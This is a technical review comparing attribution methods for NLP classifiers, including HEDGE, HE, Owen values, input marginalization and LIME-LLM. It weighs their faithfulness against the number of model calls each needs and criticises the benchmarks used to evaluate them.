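When the classifier returns 0.5 for an empty text, a word's HEDGE score is exactly twice the change in the classifier's output from adding that word to the empty text. Leave-one-out instead measures the change from removing the word from the full text.

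HEDGE's choice works well for redundant words but badly for words that modify each other. "Great" and "wonderful" each score 0.8, whereas leave-one-out gives both 0. In "not bad film", "film" has the highest score, 0, even though deleting it changes nothing. "Not" has a negative score, but deleting it lowers the probability of POSITIVE from 0.8 to 0.1. A reader who looks only at the bottom of the tree would learn little about why the classifier chose POSITIVE.

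The scores also fail the efficiency axiom, because the three words' scores add up to −1.0 while the whole text scores 0.6. An irrelevant word can get a large score. If the classifier returned 0.2 for an empty text, it would also return 0.2 for an irrelevant word alone, and the word would score −0.6. Subtracting the empty text's score from every span's score would bring the irrelevant word's score to 0, and would take one more model call.

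The restriction to neighbouring spans causes a different error. Suppose only the first and last words of a text interact. Every possible first division separates them, so the interaction adds the same amount to every candidate and does not affect where HEDGE divides the text. The two words then appear together only in the full text, where the reader cannot tell which words interact.

### How good are the phrases?

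Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE's phrases with those of ACD (agglomerative contextual decomposition), which builds its tree from the bottom up. Singh, Murdoch and Yu developed ACD in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) for networks whose internal workings are accessible.

To score a phrase, ACD splits the output of each layer of the network into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from everything else. The phrase's part of the last layer's output is its score. Computing each score takes about as long as one model call. ACD starts from single words and tries adding the next word on either side of each selected phrase. It prioritizes the additions that raise the score most, and stops when it has included every word.

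Singh and colleagues used a tree of phrases to find the source of an LSTM's error. The LSTM had correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. It reached the wrong label only when it combined the two. Scores for single words could not have shown that the error occurred at that step.

ACD takes a phrase's context into account because the network still reads the whole text, whereas HEDGE scores the phrase alone. However, ACD needs a separate rule for dividing the output at each type of layer. Singh and colleagues gave rules for LSTMs and for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with ACD only on an LSTM.

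For this comparison, Chen and colleagues defined a cohesion score. They took the most important phrase in each tree, removed its words from the text and put them back one at a time in random places. They did this 100 times per text and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. A large drop should mean the words mattered as a phrase and not just individually.

| Method and model | SST, single sentences | IMDB, whole reviews |
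|---|---|---|
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, convolutional network | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

HEDGE beat ACD on both datasets, but by only 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points of probability. The score could also be biased towards long phrases, because scattering ten words disrupts a text more than scattering two. Both methods can select very long phrases, and Chen and colleagues limited phrases to five words in their test with human readers. They did not report cohesion scores for random phrases of the same length, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from shuffling alone. The much larger drop for BERT is probably due more to BERT's sensitivity to word order than to HEDGE.

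The evidence for building the tree from the top down is even weaker. Chen and colleagues also tried building it from the bottom up, starting with single words and merging the spans with the strongest interaction, and write that this worked less well. Their example is again "a waste of good performance". Merging joined "waste" with "good" only at the last step, while dividing kept "waste of good" as a separate phrase.

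This explanation is plausible. Merging starts with single words, and in a 20-word sentence a window of two neighbours leaves out 16 words. The first merges therefore depend on rough estimates of the interactions, and later merges build on any mistakes. Dividing starts with few spans, so its first estimates are nearly exact. But one example sentence cannot show how often this matters, and a later method that merges from the bottom up scored higher than HEDGE on AOPC.

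### Joining words that are not neighbours

That method is HE, which Ju, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (2023). They see no reason to consider only neighbouring words in an explanation, because a transformer such as BERT relates all the words of a text to one another at once. In one of their examples, the label of a sentence pair depends on "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other, and no short span contains both.

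HE can start from either leave-one-out or LIME. To measure the interaction between two groups of words, it checks how much each group's score changes when the other group is missing:

interaction(a, b) = | score(a) − score(a without b) | + | score(b) − score(b without a) |

In "not bad film", "not" has a leave-one-out score of 0.7. Without "bad", the score for "not" is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, a change of 0.8. The score for "bad" also changes by 0.8 when "not" is missing, so their interaction is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. "Film" has an interaction of 0 with both words. HE therefore joins "not" and "bad" first and builds the same tree as HEDGE. Because HE's formula uses absolute values, it would also join "great" and "wonderful", which HEDGE's formula would separate.

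HE with leave-one-out first compares every pair of words, then compares each newly merged group with all the others. Ju and colleagues count about three model calls per comparison and note that storing the outputs removes about half of these calls. If HE stores every output, it needs at most 382 calls for 20 words and 39,802 for 200, about an eighth of HEDGE's upper limit without storage. HE considers many more pairs than HEDGE but needs fewer calls because it measures each interaction in only one context, with all the other words present.

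HE with LIME takes 2,000 model calls for a text of any length. To find a word's score without "bad", it draws no new masks and refits the surrogate to the existing samples that lack "bad". About half the samples lack a given word, but fewer lack every word of a larger group. With LIME's usual way of drawing masks, about a quarter of the samples lack all three words of a given group, and about a tenth lack all nine words of a larger one. The scores in the upper part of the tree are therefore noisier. Ju and colleagues limited the tree to ten layers, although they did this to save computing time.

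They also tested whether joining distant words helps. A version of HE that could merge only neighbouring groups had lower AOPC on both of their datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of sentence pairs. HEDGE has the same restriction, and this test is better evidence against it than a comparison with HEDGE itself, because the two versions of HE differed only in that restriction. Merging at random gave a small gain on the short film-review sentences and almost none on the sentence pairs.

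HE can group words that aren't next to each other, which makes its explanations harder to read. A tree of neighbouring words can be drawn above the sentence, but a group like "has, a, available" has to be shown as a list.

### Measured times

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, timed HEDGE and both versions of HE against their own method, Poincare Explanation. They explained BERT's predictions on Yelp reviews, using an RTX 3090 graphics processor:

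| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 70.3 |
| HE with LIME | 20.4 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 16.2 |
| PE | 2.2 |

HEDGE took 4.3 times as long as HE with leave-one-out, which is compatible with the call counts, but the absolute times are harder to explain. Chen, Li and colleagues give an average length of 256 for the Yelp texts, at which HEDGE could need up to 522,240 calls. That many calls in 70 seconds would be 7,400 a second, over a hundred times the speed that Yang and colleagues measured. Probably either the program made far fewer calls than the maximum or the texts were shorter. HE with LIME needs only 2,000 calls, so it probably spends most of its time fitting regressions.

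PE is fast partly because it replaces Shapley values with leave-one-out scores. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a language model can fill gaps from context, so a word's contribution to the full text already covers its contributions to smaller parts. "Not bad film" is a counterexample, since its leave-one-out scores are far from its Shapley values.

For each pair of words, PE combines this contribution with the distance between the words' meanings and their average depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. It estimates the distance and depth by projecting BERT's internal representations of the words into hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances suit tree structures. It then repeatedly joins the pair with the best combined value, even if the words are not neighbours. The 2.2 seconds do not include training the two projections. PE needs access to the model's internal representations,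 so it cannot explain a model that returns only probabilities.

According to the comparison's text, PE is six times as fast as HE with LIME, but the measured times make it nine times as fast. Chen, Li and colleagues also describe HEDGE as relying on random sampling, and Ju and colleagues ran it with three random seeds for the same reason, but the published algorithm doesn't use random sampling. Chen, Li and colleagues give O(n³) for building HEDGE's tree, which is reasonable as a running time because the number of calls grows with n² and each call takes longer on a longer text.

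### Fixed trees and Owen values

HEDGE uses most of its model calls to find the tree. The partition explainer in the SHAP library takes a tree as given, so it uses its calls only to compute the scores. These scores are Owen values, which extend the Shapley value to players who belong to teams. According to SHAP's documentation, the explainer computes them recursively through the tree.

Suppose the tree first separates "not bad" from "film" and then "not" from "bad". The explainer measures what "not bad" contributes with and without "film", and averages the two results. To score "not", it measures the word's contribution with and without "bad" in each of those two contexts, and averages the four results. "Not" contributes −0.1 without "bad" and 0.7 with it, whether or not "film" is present, so it scores 0.3. "Bad" and "film" score 0. These scores are Owen values, which always satisfy the efficiency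 axiom, unlike HEDGE's scores.

Keeping other teams whole saves calls. According to *ShapBPT* (2026), the Owen approximation only uses coalitions that do not break up a team in a separate branch. Here, the explainer never measures what "film" adds to "not" alone. In a balanced binary tree with 16 words, each word has only 16 contexts, and the whole text takes at most 256 calls instead of 65,536. By the same count, a 20-word text takes at most 448 calls and a 200-word text about 44,000. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* page, growth is quadratic for Owen values on a balanced tree and exponential for Shapley values.

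Even without these coalitions, the Owen values can differ from the Shapley values only when three or more words interact, whatever the tree. If an effect appears only when three particular words are all present, the Shapley values give each word a third of it. If the tree puts two of those words in one branch and the third in another, the Owen values give half to the separated word and a quarter to each of the others. An unsuitable tree can therefore distort the scores for longer phrases, but the Owen values still capture interactions between two distant words, which HEDGE can miss.

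One could also compute Owen values on the tree that HEDGE finds, which would give phrases that follow the model's behaviour and scores that add up. But if HEDGE splits off one word at a time, the tree is lopsided, and the words at the bottom have to be tested with every combination of the others, which again takes 2^n calls.

In practice, users limit the number of calls, so the partition explainer often stops before it reaches single words and assigns credit to whole groups instead. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page describes this as suitable for text but less so for tables. In *GrammarSHAP*, Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) criticized the results as coarse. Their method groups words using a grammatical analysis of the sentence and runs KernelSHAP on the groups at each level, treating each group as one feature.

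Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues timed three methods on a laptop, explaining DistilBERT on ten film reviews and ten single sentences. The partition explainer took 2 seconds per text and GrammarSHAP took 183. Ordinary KernelSHAP, with the word scores added up for each phrase, took 3,554 seconds, or about an hour. Much of the difference between GrammarSHAP and KernelSHAP comes from how they filled the gaps left by removed words, not from grammar. KernelSHAP used words from a background dataset, while GrammarSHAP used a mask token, which the researchers say made it 60 times as fast. They judged the quality of the explanations by looking at examples, so it is unclear whether GrammarSHAP's finer groups justify 90 times the running time of the partition explainer.

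Work on Owen values has continued in 2026, mainly for images. *ShapBPT* builds its tree from the contents of the image rather than using fixed divisions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) allows more than two parts per division. For 50 features split into two groups, each with five subgroups of five, it needs 4,096 evaluations, while a balanced binary tree needs fewer than 3,000. Wider divisions therefore need more evaluations, but they give more natural groups where two parts would be too few.

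In a 2025 master's thesis, Ballestero Ribó tested IDG, a phrase-level explanation method, on a BERT model that detects hate speech. IDG uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it needs access to the model's parameters. Its phrase scores were highly faithful, but its word scores were less faithful than SHAP's. HEDGE's word scores have a similar weakness in "not bad film", where the phrase "not bad" explains the prediction but neither word does alone.

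## Do generated replacement words give better explanations for their cost?

Deleting words or replacing them with padding produces out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the classifier's training data. If the output then changes, the cause may be the loss of the word's meaning or the broken sentence, and the word's score mixes the two effects.

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text NEGATIVE. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" POSITIVE, but deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which it labels NEGATIVE. Many words in a positive review would then get high scores, and many words in a negative review would score about 0, whatever they mean. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives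 an example of a smaller effect. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a POSITIVE probability of 0.979, and replacing the second comma with padding lowered it to 0.890, though few people would say that the comma made the review positive.

Generative methods keep the text fluent by having a language model fill each gap with a likely word. They therefore have to sample replacement words as well as coalitions. With ten candidate words per gap, a coalition with one gap has ten possible texts and a coalition with ten gaps has ten billion.

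### One gap, many candidates

Input marginalization, Kim and colleagues' method, removes one word at a time, as leave-one-out does. BERT reads the text with that word hidden and gives each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The classifier runs on the text with each candidate in place, and the value of the text without the word is the weighted average

v = Σ p(w) × f(w)

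where p(w) is BERT's probability for candidate w and f(w) is the classifier's output with w in the gap. The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average. Kim and colleagues measure it in log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

Most of the 30,522 candidates have almost no chance of appearing, so Kim and colleagues skip those below a probability threshold. The table converts their average candidate counts into model calls for 20 words, including one call for the original text. The correlation is with the scores obtained using the full vocabulary, and the times assume 65 calls a second.

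| Threshold | Candidates per word | Correlation | Calls for 20 words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,522 | 1 | 610,441 | 2.6 hours |
| 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 | 63,721 | 16 minutes |
| 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 | 15,821 | 4 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 | 3,421 | 53 seconds |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 | 661 | 10 seconds |

BERT also has to run 20 times to supply the probabilities. Kim and colleagues chose the 0.00001 threshold, but 0.001 takes about a twenty-fourth as many calls and gives nearly the same scores. A threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates because some gaps have hundreds of plausible replacements and others have one or two. Using the 1,000 most likely words gave a correlation of 0.9958, lower than with the threshold that keeps 171 words on average. Even the 661 calls are about 30 times the 21 that leave-one-out takes.

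Harbecke and Alt independently developed nearly the same method, OLM. It draws 100 replacements at random for each word instead of going through the candidates in order of probability, which takes at most 2,001 calls for 20 words. The predicted probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 across draws, so with 100 draws the standard error of a word's score is at most 0.05.

The OLM paper's example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" hardly changes the output, since the rest is still negative. But BERT's replacements for "forced" included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and with any of these the classifier switched to POSITIVE, so OLM gives "forced" a high score. Both scores are correct, because deletion measures the effect of removing the word, while OLM measures the effect of replacing it with another word the writer could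 have chosen.

The average correlation between OLM and deletion scores was 0.60 for sentence pairs, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Harbecke and Alt take the limited agreement as a sign that their method, OLM, adds something. It shows that the choice of method affects the scores, but not which scores are better.

A fluent replacement can also make a poor comparison. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that a language model can write correct sentences that make no sense for the task. If a review loses its one strong adjective, the language model may not be able to infer the original sentiment from the remaining words.

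### Changing the context instead of the word

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduces SOC (Sampling and Occlusion), which keeps the phrase it is scoring and replaces the words around it with generated ones. For each new context, SOC runs the classifier once with the phrase in place and once with padding over the phrase. The score is the average difference between the two outputs. It is meant to measure what the phrase contributes across contexts, so that a tree of phrases can show what changes when two of them combine.

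For SOC, Jin and colleagues draw 20 contexts for each phrase, replacing the ten words nearest to it. Each context takes two model calls, so one phrase takes 40 calls and 20 single words take 800. A full tree over 20 words contains 39 words and phrases and takes about 1,500 calls, roughly half of HEDGE's upper limit for finding and scoring a tree. But SOC needs a tree from another source, such as a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

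For BERT on film reviews, SOC's word scores correlated at 0.63 with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.22 for padding each word in its original context. Its phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.41. Replacing the context with generated words also worked much better than padding it.

These comparisons favor SOC. A linear classifier gives a word the same coefficient in every text, and averaging over contexts also makes a word's SOC scores more alike across texts. In "not bad film", SOC would mostly measure "bad" in contexts like "a bad film" or "very bad acting", so it would get a clearly negative score. That score is useful for building a tree but does little to explain why the classifier rated this text positive. SOC also doesn't remove the out-of-distribution problem, because half of its calls still contain a padded phrase.

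### Does input marginalization beat leave-one-out?

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization by replacing the highest-scored words one at a time until 20% of the text had changed, and measuring the average probability of the predicted label along the way. They took these replacements from BERT as well, to avoid broken text. A lower average means the method found words that matter. Input marginalization scored 0.497, against 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for an unknown-word token.

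Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that using BERT in both the method and the test had decided the result. They repeated the test with BERT replacements and with plain deletion, and added a version of leave-one-out that deletes the word outright. Lower is better:

| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
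| Film reviews, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. No other method can beat leave-one-out on the first deleted word, because leave-one-out gives its top score to the word whose deletion lowers the output most, and the test then deletes that word. A 20-word text loses only four words during the test, so this first step has a large influence on the result. AOPC, the measure behind much of the evidence for HEDGE and HE, is also a deletion test and needs the same caution.

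Tests of current language models still have this problem. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. For one Llama model judging sentence pairs, explanations based on attention beat random tokens 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement. Switching the removal method changed the verdict in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task.

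Such large gaps were unusual, and the median gap on short texts was 1.7 percentage points. The substitution test doesn't show how the model would respond to fluent text either, since it produces strings like "gorgeous a seductive an". Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting both tests. A result that holds under only one of them is weak evidence.

Pham and colleagues therefore turned to four other measures. Two are versions of ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the top-scored words from all the training and test texts, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy. Retraining ensures that the altered test texts resemble the ones the classifier was trained on. Accuracy should fall a lot if the method found the informative words. The table gives accuracy in percent on film reviews, including results for two versions of LIME discussed below. The original classifier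 reached 92.6.

| Words removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | LIME | LIME with BERT filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.6 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.9 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.9 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| 10%, replaced by BERT | 76.8 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 74.1 |
| 20%, replaced by BERT | 72.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| 30%, replaced by BERT | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

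Leave-one-out and input marginalization perform nearly equally. The only statistically significant difference is in the first row, where leave-one-out does better, and with six comparisons one such result could easily be due to chance. Removing random words left accuracy at 85% or more, so both methods do find informative words.

The third measure was agreement with words that people had highlighted as important. Leave-one-out overlapped with the highlights more than input marginalization did on film reviews, sentence pairs and a reading-comprehension dataset with texts of about 300 tokens. The difference was largest on the reading-comprehension texts, where leave-one-out found 29% of the highlighted tokens and input marginalization found 6%. For the fourth measure, a sanity check, Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer, which should completely change an explanation of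 the classifier. On film reviews, 71% of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization.

Tests using six measures and three datasets found no evidence that input marginalization is better than leave-one-out. A weakness of these tests is that they averaged over only the ten most likely replacements for each word, which takes 201 calls for 20 words. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with scores from the original threshold. But the original version did no better in the deletion test, with 0.478 against 0.473, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the result.

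### Why predictable words score near zero

One of the candidates for each gap is the word that was there before, and putting it back changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a probability of p, its score as a difference in probability is

score = (1 − p) × [ f(original) − average of f over the other candidates ]

where the average weights the candidates by their probabilities. The bracket cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 − p. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, which caps its score at 0.0003 for every possible classifier. "Air" and "balloons" are also easy to guess from the other two, so all three words score near zero. When Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier three times, those scores stayed near zero.

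This is common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of the tokens in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in the reading-comprehension texts. When the guess was right, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, which keeps a typical score below 0.2. Words are easier to guess in longer texts, which fits the poor result on the 300-token texts. A better language model would make the problem worse because it would guess the original word more often.

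An attribution score is supposed to describe the classifier, but these low scores reflect a fact about English, which is that "hot" tells a reader almost nothing that "air balloons" doesn't. Even if a classifier relied entirely on the word "hot", the word would get the same near-zero score.

Deleting one word also did little damage. It lowered classifier accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points in the three datasets, and some of that drop must come from lost meaning. Accuracy does miss changes in probability that leave the label the same, such as the one caused by padding the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun". Still, deletion seems good enough for explanations that remove one word at a time, and it needs far fewer calls.

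### Filling many gaps

LIME often removes half the words or more, which damages the text much more. Pham and colleagues found that LIME's masked texts lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points. They therefore had BERT fill each gap with the single word it predicted as most likely. Both versions of LIME used 1,000 samples per text, so the number of model calls stayed the same.

Filling the gaps with generated words improved LIME by 0.1 to 6.6 points in all six rows of the ROAR table, and by about three points in three further tests with a version of BERT trained on film reviews. Agreement with human highlights was slightly lower.

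The gain requires about 1,000 extra runs of BERT, which roughly doubles the computing time if the classifier is the same size as BERT. Doubling plain LIME's samples would take about as long but would probably help less. By the rough formula given earlier for long texts, a surrogate that is typically off by 0.1 has a standard error of 0.009 after 1,000 samples and 0.006 after 2,000. Sampling noise was already small, so the gain more likely comes from the cleaner text.

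BERT sometimes restores the word that the mask removed. LIME then treats the word as absent even though it is in the classifier's input. If this happens in half of the texts where a word was masked, the word's score falls to about half of what it should be. Masking many words at once weakens this effect, because BERT has less context to predict from, but does not remove it.

Leave-one-out did surprisingly well. With 21 calls for a 20-word text, it beat LIME with BERT-generated replacements in three of the six rows and lost in the other three. Flaws in ROAR may affect this comparison. With plain LIME, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when the share of deleted words went from 20% to 30%, although the texts contained less information. The retrained classifier may have learned from the pattern of deletions. If the method removes the positive words from every positive review, the negative words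 that remain become a sign of a positive review.

### Language models that write the whole neighbourhood

Other methods generate complete texts similar to the original instead of masking words. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Zimek and colleagues, 2023) describes XPROA, which converts the text into a vector, moves it towards texts with the opposite label, and turns the new vectors back into text. A very short text therefore no longer limits the number of samples. But Cai and colleagues found that XPROA's explanations depended strongly on the network that generated the texts. They also built XPROB, a version that edits texts using word sequences from existing ones and needs no such network.

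*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to generate texts that can include words the original lacks, and ensures that these texts cover every label involved. It also reports which edits would most affect the classifier's decision, which a list of word scores cannot do. According to *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), *LLiMe* suggests about 30 generated texts per explanation, far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000 samples.

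Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together. If every generated text that drops "wonderful" also drops "music", no regression can separate the two words. Their own method, LIME-LLM, brings back the mask. It works as follows:

1. Choose 20 masks, each of which fixes the words that must stay exactly as they are.
2. Send one prompt asking a language model to fill the gaps, with one text per mask.
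3. For half of the texts, ask for words that keep the predicted label. For the other half, ask for words that would change it, and forbid synonyms of the important hidden words.
4. Run the classifier on the 20 texts and fit a weighted linear surrogate, as in LIME. The weight is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and one on meaning.

For the texts meant to change the label, the masks are more likely to cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, because the language model could do little to change the label by replacing other words.

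The test used 50 film reviews (SST-2), 50 hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain) and 50 ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), all of which BERT had classified correctly. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a highlighted word scores higher than one without a highlight. A random ranking gets 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
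| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, ahead of Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the classifier's parameters. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-scored words are highlighted ones, Integrated Gradients beat LIME-LLM on SST-2 and, narrowly, on HateXplain.

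With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per text. LLiMe made 3,550 language-model calls for the 150 texts and took over four minutes per text. It also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. LIME-LLM makes 20 model calls compared with LIME's thousands, but a BERT classifier could process about 1,500 masked texts in 23 seconds.

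### How much do 20 texts show?

LIME's result in this test is suspicious. Broken text should make its ranking uninformative, which would give a value near 0.5. Its value of 0.255 on CoLA means that it usually ranked the highlighted words below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM.

A label mix-up would produce this pattern. By default, the lime package explains the class numbered 1, which in the usual numbering of these datasets means "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and POSITIVE in SST-2. All the CoLA and HateXplain test texts belong to other classes, so their scores would be reversed. Half of the SST-2 texts are positive, so the errors would roughly cancel out and give a score of about 0.5. This is only a guess, but until someone rules it out, the reported improvement of 34% to 135% over LIME is not good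 evidence that generated words give better explanations.

The small number of samples is a separate problem. A surrogate for a 20-word text has 21 unknowns, so 20 generated texts and the original barely determine it even if the classifier's output is a simple sum of word effects. That leaves no extra samples to average out interactions between words or variation in the generated replacements. Ten of the texts are also meant to leave the label unchanged, so they may do little to distinguish the effects of different words. Mihaila and colleagues made one language-model call per text and did not repeat the runs, so the stability of the scores is unknown.

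With so few texts, the result depends heavily on what they contain. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for a review with "wonderful", 0.9 if "superb" replaces it and 0.1 if "dreadful" does. "Wonderful" contributes 0 compared with the label-preserving replacement and 0.8 compared with the label-changing one. An even mix of the two gives 0.4, which depends on the mix as much as on the classifier. The choice of masks also affects the result. If "wonderful" is missing from all ten label-changing texts and present in the other ten, it gets credit for the whole change in output, even if the language model caused the change by writing "boring" in another gap.

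The choice of language model matters too. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578, well below that of Integrated Gradients. That drop is several times as large as LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients with Claude.

Finally, an explanation that agrees with human highlights may not be faithful, because highlights show which words people find important and a classifier may use others. Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between agreement and faithfulness on sentence pairs. They used about 400 texts for each of three models, enough to detect all but a weak relationship. A method can also agree well with people without running the classifier. While preparing their data, Mihaila and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the important words in film reviews, and its choices matched human highlights with an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is a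 perfect match.

LIME-LLM also had advantages over the other methods in this test. Mihaila and colleagues tuned its prompt on highlights that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated for SST-2 and CoLA. They describe the test highlights for these datasets as human annotations, but according to their appendix, a language model proposed the highlights and two people checked them. LIME-LLM's high scores may therefore partly reflect similarities between language models' choices of important words.

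A more convincing test would use a classifier deliberately trained to rely on an odd clue, such as the word "Tuesday", and to ignore sentiment. A faithful method should give "Tuesday" the top score. LIME-LLM might instead pick out "wonderful", because its masks and prompts start from the assumption that sentiment words matter.

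## Which method is most faithful for the same number of model calls?

None of the benchmarks below gives LIME, SampleShapley and HEDGE the same number of model calls, so the answer has to come from comparisons of a few methods at a time. The table shows how many calls one explanation takes, using the counts from earlier sections:

| Method | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
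| Leave-one-out | 21 | 201 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| SampleShapley, 100 orders, separate draws for each word | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| SampleShapley, 100 orders, walks | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| HEDGE, word scores only | 20 | 200 |
| HEDGE, full tree, upper limit | 3,040 | 318,400 |
| Input marginalization, threshold 0.00001 | 15,821 | about 158,000 |
| LIME-LLM | 20 | 20 |

Input marginalization and LIME-LLM also run a language model, and the table doesn't count those runs. The figure for input marginalization on 200 words is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that words are as hard to guess in a long text as in a short one.

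The ranking depends on the length of the text. LIME makes more calls than SampleShapley on a 20-word sentence but far fewer on a 200-word review, where it has to estimate ten times as many scores from the same 5,000 calls.

### The HEDGE benchmark of 2020

Chen and colleagues tested how well each method finds the words that matter to an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT. They used the SST test set, which has 1,821 short film-review texts, and 2,000 longer reviews from IMDB. They deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured AOPC, the average drop in the predicted label's probability:

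| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |

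HEDGE came first in all six columns, but it led the second-best method by less than 0.02 in five of them. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and an AOPC value on SST has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so some of these leads may be luck.

SampleShapley also made 100 to 200 times as many model calls as HEDGE needed for its word scores. The paper does not give the number of samples for LIME or KernelSHAP, so KernelSHAP's low scores could come from the method or from too few samples.

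HEDGE's word scores and leave-one-out take almost the same number of calls, so comparing them is fair. On SST with BERT, the gap between them was only 0.015, and SampleShapley scored no better than leave-one-out despite making thousands more calls. On IMDB, HEDGE led leave-one-out by 0.076 to 0.153. Long reviews often repeat a point, and leave-one-out underrates redundant words. This is decent evidence for scoring each word alone, as HEDGE does, when the review is long and the budget is n calls.

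Leave-one-out beat HEDGE when the test deleted only a few words. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because leave-one-out picks words by the same criterion the test uses, a bias of deletion tests discussed in the previous section.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the top 20% of words with padding and averaged the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. They call this measure log-odds, and lower is better. With BERT, it gave these results:

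| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | −0.862 | −1.126 |
| SampleShapley | −0.836 | −1.037 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.765 | −0.917 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.723 | −0.849 |
| LIME | −0.186 | −0.133 |

HEDGE's −0.862 means the probability typically fell to 42% of its original value, compared with 49% for leave-one-out. KernelSHAP does better than leave-one-out on both datasets here, although it did worse on both by AOPC. The reversal could be due to the change from deletion to padding, or to the logarithm, which gives a lot of weight to texts whose probability falls almost to zero.

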